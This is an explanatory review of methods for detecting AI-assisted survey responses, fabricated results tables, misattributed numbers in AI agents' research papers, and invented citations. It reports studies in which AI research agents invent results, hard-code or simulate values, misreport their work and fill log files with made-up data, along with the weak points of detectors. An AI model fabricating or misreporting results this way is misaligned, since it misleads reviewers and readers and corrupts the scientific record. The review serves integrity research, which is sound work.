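Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė knew which answers came from people, but in a real investigation the suspect file may be the only one of its kind, and any comparison sample may be flawed. Hou and Wang warn that even a proper survey can miss part of the population or measure it badly, so a benchmark should come with a description of whom it represents and how precise it is.

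Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, measured how a flawed reference sample affects a detector that works on written survey answers. The detector compares each respondent with five people known to be human, looking at how many questions they answered, how long their shortest answer is, how much their answers vary in length and how closely the answers match the questions. Against AI agents that imitated specific respondents, the average AUROC was 0.751. It fell to 0.730 when one of the five reference respondents was actually an AI agent, and to 0.692 when two were. Using people from a different survey as the reference also made the detector noticeably worse.

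Contamination on that scale is realistic for new online samples. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using language models, and an estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers used them when summarising texts. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using surveys from before 2020. An investigator can do the same for a standard questionnaire, but not for questions about a new drug or a recent event.

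Published results can sometimes replace a comparison sample. Earlier studies report how reliable the scales of many standard questionnaires are, and in the Lithuanian audit the scales were usually more reliable in the models' answers than in the human ones. But the median difference was only 0.05, which ordinary differences between studies could easily hide. The narrow spread of answers is a larger signal, but papers rarely report how much one person's answers vary.

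Even with a clean sample, a flag from a detector like this one is weak evidence. With the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine respondents, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 27.7% of the AI agents. At those rates, about 73% of flags would be correct if a third of respondents were AI agents, but only 38% if a tenth were. Wang and colleagues recommend reviewing flagged respondents by hand and not refusing to pay them based on a score.

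## Invented results tables in AI-written papers

The evidence in a machine learning paper is usually a few tables of scores, and a language model can write such tables without running any experiment. Most existing software for checking tables doesn't address this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, discusses a tool that estimates whether a computer has read a table correctly, not whether an experiment produced the numbers. Huang and colleagues built TAB-AUDIT to detect papers with invented results from the tables alone, without the code or raw outputs.

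### Building the benchmark

Huang and colleagues collected preprints on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. They used only papers posted within the previous month, so that the models in the study were unlikely to have seen them in training. After they removed papers that reported no experiments or had unusable tables, 1,012 remained.

To get fabricated papers on the same subjects, Huang and colleagues grouped recent papers by the similarity of their abstracts and gave GPT-4o several abstracts from one line of research. They asked it to find a gap, propose an idea and write the complete paper, including results tables. GPT-4o ran no experiments, so it made up every result in the 976 usable papers this produced. The researchers trained their classifiers on 1,490 of the 1,988 papers, set the threshold with another 100 and tested on the remaining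 398. They also built a second test set of 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2 and 203 by people, to see how well the detector worked on papers from a model not included in its training.

Three doctoral students in computer science also tried the task. They saw 50 tables, half of them invented, without the surrounding papers, and reached an AUROC of 0.66. The figure is rough with so few readers, but the invented tables evidently don't look fake at a glance.

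### Perplexity and the gap between wording and digits

TAB-AUDIT relies on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model gives each of the n pieces of a text, xᵢ, a probability p based on the pieces before it, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely pieces of text. The model that does the scoring is called the observer, and it need not be the model that wrote the paper. Huang and colleagues tried three observers: GPT-2, from 2019, and the small open models Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B.

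The detector processes each table as follows:

1. It writes the table out as a line of text, with the title, headings, row labels and cells.
2. It makes a copy in which a placeholder replaces every number, which leaves only the wording.
3. It makes another copy that keeps only the numbers, split into digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4".
4. The observer calculates the perplexity of each copy.
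5. The detector subtracts the perplexity of the wording from that of the digits and compresses the result with a logarithm, so that extreme tables don't dominate.

z = PPL(digits) − PPL(wording)

gap score = sign(z) × log(1 + |z|)

A language model trained on many results tables can easily imitate their headings and row labels, but it has no measurements to put in the cells. Invented tables should therefore combine conventional wording with less typical numbers, which gives a high gap score.

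Here is a small made-up table:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.4 |
| Ours | 74.9 |

The digit copy is "7 1 . 4 7 4 . 9". Suppose the observer gives these eight pieces probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The second 7 gets 0.4 because accuracies in the same table are often close together. The perplexity of the digits is then 5.2. If the wording has a perplexity of 3.0, the gap score is log(1 + 2.2), or about 1.2.

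If 74.9 were changed to 98.6, and the observer gave the 9 a probability of only 0.02 with everything else unchanged, the digits' perplexity would rise to 7.6 and the gap score to 1.7. But if the same numbers appeared under unusual headings with a perplexity of 30, the score would be about −3.2. A surprising number therefore raises the score, and so does predictable wording. Neither proves that the number was invented, since some systems do reach 98.6% on an easy test.

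The detector combines the gap score with the perplexities of the wording, the digits and the whole table. When a paper has several tables, the detector takes the median of each feature across them.

### Tables that are too tidy

Other features can be calculated without a language model. Huang and colleagues computed simple statistics from the numbers in tables written by people and in tables generated by GPT-4o, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the differences with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical standard deviation within the groups. The last column gives the smallest d among the three models.

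| Feature (average per table) | Human | GPT-4o | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in which one number is the difference between two others | 0.497 | 0.235 | 0.64 |
| Rows in which one number is the percentage change between two others | 0.357 | 0.169 | 0.53 |
| Share of the most common value | 0.113 | 0.199 | 0.63 |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 0.190 | 0.418 | 0.59 |
| Strength of the trend down a column | 0.558 | 0.704 | 0.58 |
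| How nearly sorted the columns are | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.40 |
| Decimal places per number | 1.589 | 0.987 | 0.39 |

The check for differences looks for rows in which one number is the difference between two others, such as scores of 71.4 and 74.9 and a gain of 3.5. Human tables contained such rows about twice as often as GPT-4o's, which repeated values more and had smoother trends. The number of decimal places also varied less across GPT-4o's tables, with a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 1.05 for human tables. The two smaller models were further from the human averages than GPT-4o on every feature except decimal places, where Llama was closer.

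None of these differences alone is large enough to identify a fabricated table. If a feature follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.64 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, roughly what the doctoral students achieved.

Much of the tidiness could also come from the size of the tables. A column of two different numbers always either rises or falls. Three different numbers in random order rise or fall throughout a third of the time, and five do so only once in 60. Each value makes up 20% of the entries in a table of five different numbers and 11% in a table of nine. These figures are almost exactly the GPT-4o and human averages, respectively, for the most common value. The check for differences favours wide tables, because a row of eight numbers contains 56 sets of three and a row of three contains only one. Small tables will therefore tend to look suspicious on all of these features,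 whoever wrote them. The paper's example of a GPT-4o table has only four numbers, comparing a baseline with a "Proposed Framework" on two measures. Comparing invented and genuine tables of the same size would show how much of the tidiness is not due to size.

GPT-5.2's example is harder to fault. It compares four systems on four combinations of English and Chinese and adds an average for each system. Scores rise from top to bottom in all five columns, and the proposed system scores highest in each. Researchers often list weaker systems first, but real improvements are seldom this even. However, all four averages are correct. In another GPT-5.2 paper, a table of processing times lists 18 and 220 milliseconds with a total of 238, and its other three totals are also correct. Two tables are weak evidence, but they suggest that arithmetic errors may not remain a sign of invention. GRIM and statcheck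 could not test either table, because neither contains group sizes or p-values.

### Good ranking, poor detection

The best version of TAB-AUDIT uses all the features in a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Huang and colleagues set its threshold to flag 5% of genuine papers:

| | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o papers | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
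| GPT-5.2 papers | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The detector missed nearly four out of five GPT-5.2 papers despite an AUROC of 0.883. The AUROC depends on all the scores, but the detection rate depends on how the fabricated papers compare with the highest-scoring genuine ones. Suppose 10 of 100 genuine papers have very odd tables and score above all 100 fabricated papers, while the other 90 score below them all. A random fabricated paper then outscores a random genuine one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a user who accepts only five false alarms has to put the threshold among the ten odd papers, and so catches none of the fabricated ones.

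One version of TAB-AUDIT used only the four perplexity features, with Qwen as the observer, and had an AUROC of 0.808 on the GPT-5.2 set. But at its threshold it flagged 3.0% of the fabricated papers and 5.5% of the genuine ones, so a flag was a slight sign that the paper was genuine.

The threshold is also unreliable, because only 51 of the 100 papers used to set it were written by people. A 5% false positive rate corresponds to only two or three of those 51, so a few unusual papers largely determined the threshold. In further runs with different training data and observers, thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate flagged between 4% and 17% of the genuine papers.

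If one paper in ten were fabricated, about 66% of the detector's flags would be correct at the GPT-4o rates, but only 31% at the GPT-5.2 rates.

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It flagged 17, or 1.2%. With a false positive rate of 5%, it should have flagged about 73 even if every paper was genuine. The threshold therefore seems to be stricter for published conference papers than for the preprints used to set it. Huang and colleagues recommend manual review of the flagged papers and do not treat the flags as evidence of misconduct.

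### Authorship or fabrication?

Every fabricated paper in the benchmark has an AI author, and every genuine one is supposed to have human authors. The detector can therefore succeed by recognising how GPT-4o lays out a table, whether or not the numbers are real. Huang and colleagues' own results give reason to suspect that it does. They also tested groups of features separately on the GPT-4o papers, and the ranges below cover the three observers:

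| Features | AUROC | Detection rate at a nominal 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the tables | 0.963 | 85% |
| Digit patterns and decimals | 0.950 | 70% |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.863–0.890 | 19–26% |
| Perplexity of the wording | 0.838–0.853 | 16–19% |
| Gap between wording and digits | 0.637–0.794 | 14–21% |
| Everything, in a random forest | 0.987–0.988 | 93–95% |

Shape here includes the number of rows and columns and the proportion of the table that is headings. Shape alone caught 85% of the fabricated papers, although it contains no information about the values in the cells. A researcher who measured every number and asked GPT-4o to arrange them in a table might well get the same shape, and might be flagged for it. The wording, with all the numbers hidden, also separated the two groups fairly well. Huang and colleagues present the gap score as their most important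 feature, but by itself it had the lowest AUROC of all.

The digit patterns and decimals are better evidence that the numbers themselves differ, but authorship could still explain part of the difference, because a model writing up genuine results may round them more than a person would. The detector may have done poorly on GPT-5.2 because it had learned GPT-4o's style, or because GPT-5.2 invents more realistic numbers.

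*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has the same flaw. The researchers had GPT-5 write papers with invented results and mixed 50 of these with 50 real submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They then asked three OpenAI models which papers contained fabricated or unsupported material. When o3 had no other task, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 24% of the fabricated papers and 12% of the real ones. The highest accuracy was 67%, which o3 reached when it also wrote a full review. A model could have got every answer right just by recognising AI writing, so the confound should have made the task easier. These models are old now, and a current one might do much better.

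### Genuine results written up by AI

Separating the effects of AI authorship from those of fabrication would require adding genuine results written up by AI. The cleanest experiment would give the same model the same instructions for two papers, one based on the records of a real experiment and one with no data behind it. A detector of fabrication should flag only the second, while a detector of AI authorship would flag both. A simpler alternative is to delete the numbers from genuine tables and have a model fill in the blanks. The real and fabricated versions would then have the same wording and shape, so a detector could distinguish them only by their numbers.

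Suitable papers already exist. *FARS* (2026) presents an automated system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers on AI, keeping the code, logs and results. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent compare AI-written papers with their code, and it confirmed 97.9% of the 1,352 claims in 30 FARS papers. If TAB-AUDIT flagged most of these papers, it would clearly be detecting AI authorship rather than invented results. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because the detector might not recognise the style of the models behind FARS.

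*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) offers another possible test. It compares 117 computer science papers that AI agents wrote for the study with the agents' files. Mismatches appeared in 5% of the papers by the agent Codex and 77% of those by Kimi Code. A fabrication detector should therefore flag Kimi Code's papers far more often, although a difference in the agents' styles could have the same effect. No one seems to have published a test of a table detector on any of these collections.

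Papers by AI agents also differ from the benchmark because they often mix genuine and invented results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that tended to make up results when reviewers' feedback asked for further experiments. These included results of ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent data did not stop this unless it also received enough information about the real experiments. TAB-AUDIT would probably miss a paper like this, because one invented table among several genuine ones barely changes the medians.

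Agents sometimes generate invented numbers with code instead of writing them directly into a table, as GPT-4o did for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues counted 1,174 claims where the code did not carry out the experiment described in the paper. In 44.6% of them, simulated or preset values replaced part of the experiment. One submission to a conference for AI-written papers reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, but its code had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. The noise does not have the digit patterns typical of a language model, but the preset value is visible in the code.

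## Tracing reported numbers to the files they came from

The success rate of 0.85 looked ordinary in the paper, and only someone reading the code could easily see that it was preset. Readers of most papers never see the code, logs and result files behind the tables. But AI research agents do all their work on a computer that can keep every file they write, so an examiner can compare a reported number with the output that supposedly produced it.

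Keeping an experiment's files does not connect them to the paper. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment log shows a smaller one. An ordinary activity log lists every call to a model or tool in order, but doesn't record which result supports which sentence. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes a similar point about experiment trackers, programs that record the settings and results of each run. Someone has to compare those records with the paper to find a mismatch.

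### How often agents' papers fail integrity checks

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives an early estimate that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. It includes 201 machine learning research tasks but tests the coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on only ten. In eight of those ten, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the model is now very old.

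The agent often invented these results after its code failed to run, even when instructed not to fabricate any. Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the papers alone, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should give about 0.5. The language models that graded the work also had the code and logs, and found more cases than the reviewers.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much newer and larger test, in which nine agents worked on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Each agent received a published paper with its code and data, and had to write a follow-up in a direction proposed by one of the original authors. The instructions required every number in the new paper to match an entry in the agent's logs. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times against a list of integrity conditions.

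Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, failed on all 15 problems. A submission failed if it missed any one of about 18 conditions, but none of those six agents' submissions would have passed even if only 90% of the conditions had been required.

Of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. Many of the discrepancies were small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

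### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

A number that contradicts the evidence may be invented, or it may be a real result in the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 were traceable, meaning a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 matched only a value recorded for something else, and six matched nothing relevant in the files.

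So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had already certified, and after correcting for this, the share was 81%. These are some of the examples:

| Reported in the paper | What the value was in the files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result for the baseline |
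| Average error over three runs | The error in one run |
| Cost multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The last match looks like a coincidence, and coincidental matches are common in files with so many numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, and about 87% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would usually have a match too, so an annotator could mistake it for a misattributed one. The annotators checked what each matching value described and reported only a few matches with unrelated lines, so misattribution is probably common, though the figure of four in five may include some invented numbers.

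*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also provides independent evidence of misattribution. It audited 75 papers by five research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For tasks with reproducible scores, Meng and colleagues reran the submitted code and compared the results with the scores reported in the papers. For one system, AI Scientist-v2, the scores matched in only five of 12 papers. Four of the other seven gave a real score from a different run. One of these reported 25.39, a score from an ablation run, when the selected solution had scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although one of the four papers understated its score.

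### Matching the words as well as the value

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported value. This check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled.

They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the words that label the value in the files. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

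1. Extract each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, use the row label, column heading and caption instead.
2. List every number in the result files and logs, with its label. Leave out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the entries that round to the reported value, ignoring large dumps of raw data.
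4. Score each matching entry by the words it shares with the paper, and keep the best score.
5. Create ten decoys by moving the reported value up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. Score each decoy in the same way.
6. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and every decoy scores lower.

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that label an entry, the score is

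score = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )

The top of the fraction counts the shared words, and the bottom penalises long labels that would overlap with almost anything.

Suppose a paper reports a test accuracy of 0.846 for a new model, and the checker keeps the words "new", "model", "test" and "accuracy". The files contain two entries:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| results, new, test, accuracy | 0.8463 |
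| results, new, training, accuracy | 0.8521 |

The first entry rounds to 0.846. It shares three words with the paper, and the two sets together contain five different words, so the score is 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67. One of the decoys, 0.852, matches the second entry, which shares only two words out of six and scores 2 / (√6 × √4) = 0.41. No other decoy matches anything, so the checker certifies 0.846.

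If the paper reports 0.852 as the test accuracy, a simple search would accept it. The checker scores it 0.41, above the threshold, but does not certify it because the decoy 0.846 scores 0.67. The checker avoids the error only because the two accuracies are close together. If the training accuracy had been 0.871, no decoy would have reached 0.846, and the checker would have certified the wrong number.

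Labels in real files are often less similar to the text, so the threshold matters more. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything. In submissions they drew after finishing the checker, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The checker's coverage, the share of all reported results that it certifies, was only 23%.

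Comparing words accounts for most of the checker's protection against misattribution. Without the decoys, the checker certified 103 numbers, of which 95 (also 92%) were traceable. The decoys help more against invented numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues entered deliberately wrong values, the decoys reduced the share certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

### Why an uncertified number may still be right

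After weighting, 72% of the numbers that the checker did not certify were traceable in the first sample and 57% in the second. The annotators could recognize when a file and a sentence described the same quantity in different words, but the checker counts only exact matches.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, it had found the right entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several results and so contained many unrelated words. For six, neighbouring results had such similar labels that a decoy scored equally well. For the other 18, the wrong entry, often a line in a log, scored highest.

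A language model can recognise different wordings. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide as the annotators, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. These are the results for all 211 numbers:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
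| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

If an examiner treated every number that the checker left uncertified as unsupported, the detection rate would be 87%, but the false positive rate would be 51%. Only 46 of the 126 flagged numbers (37%) would be unsupported. The language model would flag about 42 numbers, of which 34 (81%) would be unsupported. These shares would differ in a representative sample, but the language model is better than the checker for finding suspicious numbers.

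The 19 unsupported numbers that it accepted were all real values attributed to the wrong source, so it missed 40% of the misattributed numbers in the sample. Requiring both methods to accept a number helps. Of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were traceable. An examiner could therefore accept the numbers that pass both checks and have a person review the rest.

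The labels are not perfect. Both annotators belonged to the research team, although they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source".

### Automated judges that disagree

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in *Into the Unknown* and the agent with the most passes. To see how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. It passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

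Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then those running on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The share of conditions that each group failed was:

| Agents | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. It may favour models from its own company, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, and the two judges also ran in different software.

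Some of the disagreement may be noise. Claude Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues had both models grade 52 submissions four times each, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong, and nobody has checked them against a human audit of the same files. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to assess some of the papers, and the automated grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists were assessing the science in the papers, not looking for misreported numbers in the agents' files. The 21 passes out of 135 are therefore specific to this judge, but the finding that most submissions have problems is more secure.

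Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran their checker on 99 submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, which had done well with the official judge. They suggest that the judge mainly assessed headline results, since only two or three of its conditions per paper concerned tracing numbers.

The gap may also reflect how the agents label their files. The checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so it could not have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers unless that agent's files were unusually easy to match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this explanation because the checker found traceable numbers about as often for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents combined. But that comparison included only 34 of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers, and the result for GPT-6 Astra comes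 from four papers.

### Recording the source while writing

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if agents recorded the source of each number as they wrote. Yin and colleagues propose storing every claim as a separate record that contains a link to its evidence, the exact value used and the result of any check. They describe this format but have not tested it on a collection of papers.

Meng and colleagues built a simpler version into their research system, ScientistOne. As ScientistOne writes, it tags each sentence that contains a number with a line in the experiment log, and a program compares the two values. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures were mistakes in extracting the numbers.

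This check allows a relative difference of up to 5%, so it would accept the change from 81.8% to 84.8% that Nguyen and Bagci used as an example, which is a relative difference of 3.7%. A tag that points to the wrong run would also pass, although another step compares the paper's main score with that of the selected solution.

Tracing a number to its file also doesn't help if the file itself is invented. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents tried to reproduce physics papers, describes agents that wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, and then filled the output files with hard-coded values or points from a fitted curve. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites similar behaviour in other research systems. Every number in the resulting paper could match its file exactly, so an examiner would have to read the code that wrote the file or rerun the experiment to expose the invention.

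### What is left for digit and distribution tests

A misattributed number is a real measurement, so its digits come from the same kind of process as those of the correct number. In the AI Scientist-v2 paper, the same scoring program produced both 25.39 and 22.79, and no digit test could identify the correct one. If an agent swaps two results in a table, the digit counts don't change. Tests that use only the published table, such as TAB-AUDIT, therefore have little evidence for detecting misattribution.

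Arithmetic checks can catch a few of these errors. If a paper lists the results of three runs and then reports one of them as their average, a reader can find the error by recalculating the average. A standard deviation reported as a mean may fall outside the stated scale.

Digit and distribution tests may be more useful on the result files than on the paper, because a file may contain thousands of values where the paper has a few dozen. Points copied from a fitted curve lack the random variation of noisy measurements, but checking for this would not work for every experiment, since many genuine simulations also produce smooth curves.

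## How invented references look, and how many reach print

A reference is easier to trace than a number, because anyone can search for the article it names. Researchers have therefore audited references on a much larger scale than numbers. The largest study covers more than 100 million references.

### How models put a reference together

A reference lists authors, a title, a journal or conference, a year and often an identifier such as a DOI. A model can get some of these right and invent the others, so much of an invented reference is often correct.

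Some invented references credit real researchers with an article they never wrote. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one written by an AI model. It attributes a 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider, who has studied such treatments for teenagers. The volume and page numbers fit the journal. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but does not resolve.

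Some references give a real article the wrong authors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, that cited a real article on testing how well models reason. The reference left out two authors, added someone else and named the wrong conference. This is misattribution because the article exists, but some audits count it together with fabrication.

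A model can also blend several works. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of generating images and got "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", attributed to Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow's group published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other people have written surveys of the subject. The model apparently combined a survey's subtitle with the names of Goodfellow's group and the journal of the 2020 article.

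In other cases the title is close to a real one. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a reference to "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases". The real article's title is longer and attributes "human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do" to large language models. The reference also had the wrong first names for two authors (Ceyda for Cigdem and Nora for Nico) and the wrong journal, with a DOI in that journal's format.

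Wholly invented references can be crude or convincing. One of Ansari's examples credits an article on avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another has "Firstname Lastname" in place of an author. But "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras" sounds like a normal conference paper, and only a search of the proceedings shows that it isn't there.

A false identifier may lead nowhere or to an unrelated article. In the second case, a reader who clicks the link without reading the page will think the reference is fine. False references are hardest to notice when the identifier is correct. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, that had the right preprint number but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checks whether the number leads to the right work would approve it.

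It is unclear which kind of invented reference is most common. Ansari sorted 100 invented references from NeurIPS papers and labelled 66 wholly invented and 27 partly corrupted. İlter found only 13 invented references in 50 survey papers, but nine were distorted versions of real works. One person did the sorting in each study. The difference may come from how hard each person looked for an original, since a reference with a heavily altered title looks wholly invented until someone finds the work it was based on.

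An invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used a language model. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a nonexistent conference paper listed in Google Scholar, where authors could copy it in good faith. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 papers that cited a real article under the same wrong title, and traces the mistake to the "cite" button on a conference website. It also reports a paper at a security conference in 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, that cited a nonexistent article.

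### Accuracy on heavily cited papers

If a model reproduces what appeared often in its training data, as the birthday example suggests, it should make fewer mistakes about famous papers. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

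For the real papers, Niimi measured how close each generated reference was to the true one, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Closeness rose with the logarithm of the number of times other works had cited the paper:

closeness ≈ 0.13 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

On this line, a tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20. The correlation was strong, at 0.75, but citation counts explain only a little over half of the variation.

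The model began to get titles and first authors right for papers with fairly few citations, but it rarely got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suspects that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular. A larger study of several models, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), found that author names were the least accurate field for every model, perhaps because a long list offers many chances for a mistake.

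Niimi also proposes two thresholds. At around 90 citations the model starts to recall papers instead of inventing them, and from about 1,250 it recalls them almost word for word. The second threshold is doubtful, because Niimi's list of errors includes a paper with 12,218 citations, which the model assigned to the wrong journal and dated three years too late. The list also includes the Goodfellow blend, whose closest original has 19,612 citations. The general trend is much better supported than either number, although it comes from one older model and 100 references.

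Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in references from 13 models. The titles that recurred across runs belonged to famous papers. The share of invented references also rose with the supposed publication date, from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. This is partly because a model's training data contains no articles published after the data was collected.

This makes detection harder because databases also tend to have gaps for obscure and very recent work, so the genuine references that a search is most likely to miss resemble the ones models tend to invent.

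### Measuring the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a way to estimate how many references are invented without having to decide about each one. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who asked models for random numbers.) They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, dating from 2020 to 2025, and proceeded as follows:

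1. Extract the references from each paper and isolate their titles.
2. Search for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references and left 4.9%.
3. Use GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that are probably not academic works, such as news articles. This reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
4. Extract the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeat the search. This left 1.54%.
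5. Look for the rest in Google Scholar. Accept a reference if there is a clear match, or if several papers consistently cite a work with that title.
6. Calculate the share that is still unmatched in each period, and subtract the share from before language models came into wide use.

In simplified form, the estimate is

excess = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022. ChatGPT had barely appeared by then, so Zhao and colleagues attribute these early cases to garbled entries and to genuine works missing from the databases. If those problems stayed equally common, any later rise above that level must have a new cause.

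Suppose that 0.5% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% are now. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, so about four in nine of the references now unmatched are invented. Like an estimate of excess deaths during a heatwave, this figure describes a whole population, and it cannot show that a particular reference was invented or that its author is at fault.

The results for August 2025 were:

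| Archive | References examined, 2020–2025 | Excess rate | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medicine and biology journals) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

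Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 by assuming that the trends continued until December. The method is less precise than this figure suggests, because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of the papers, and the last four months of the year are a projection.

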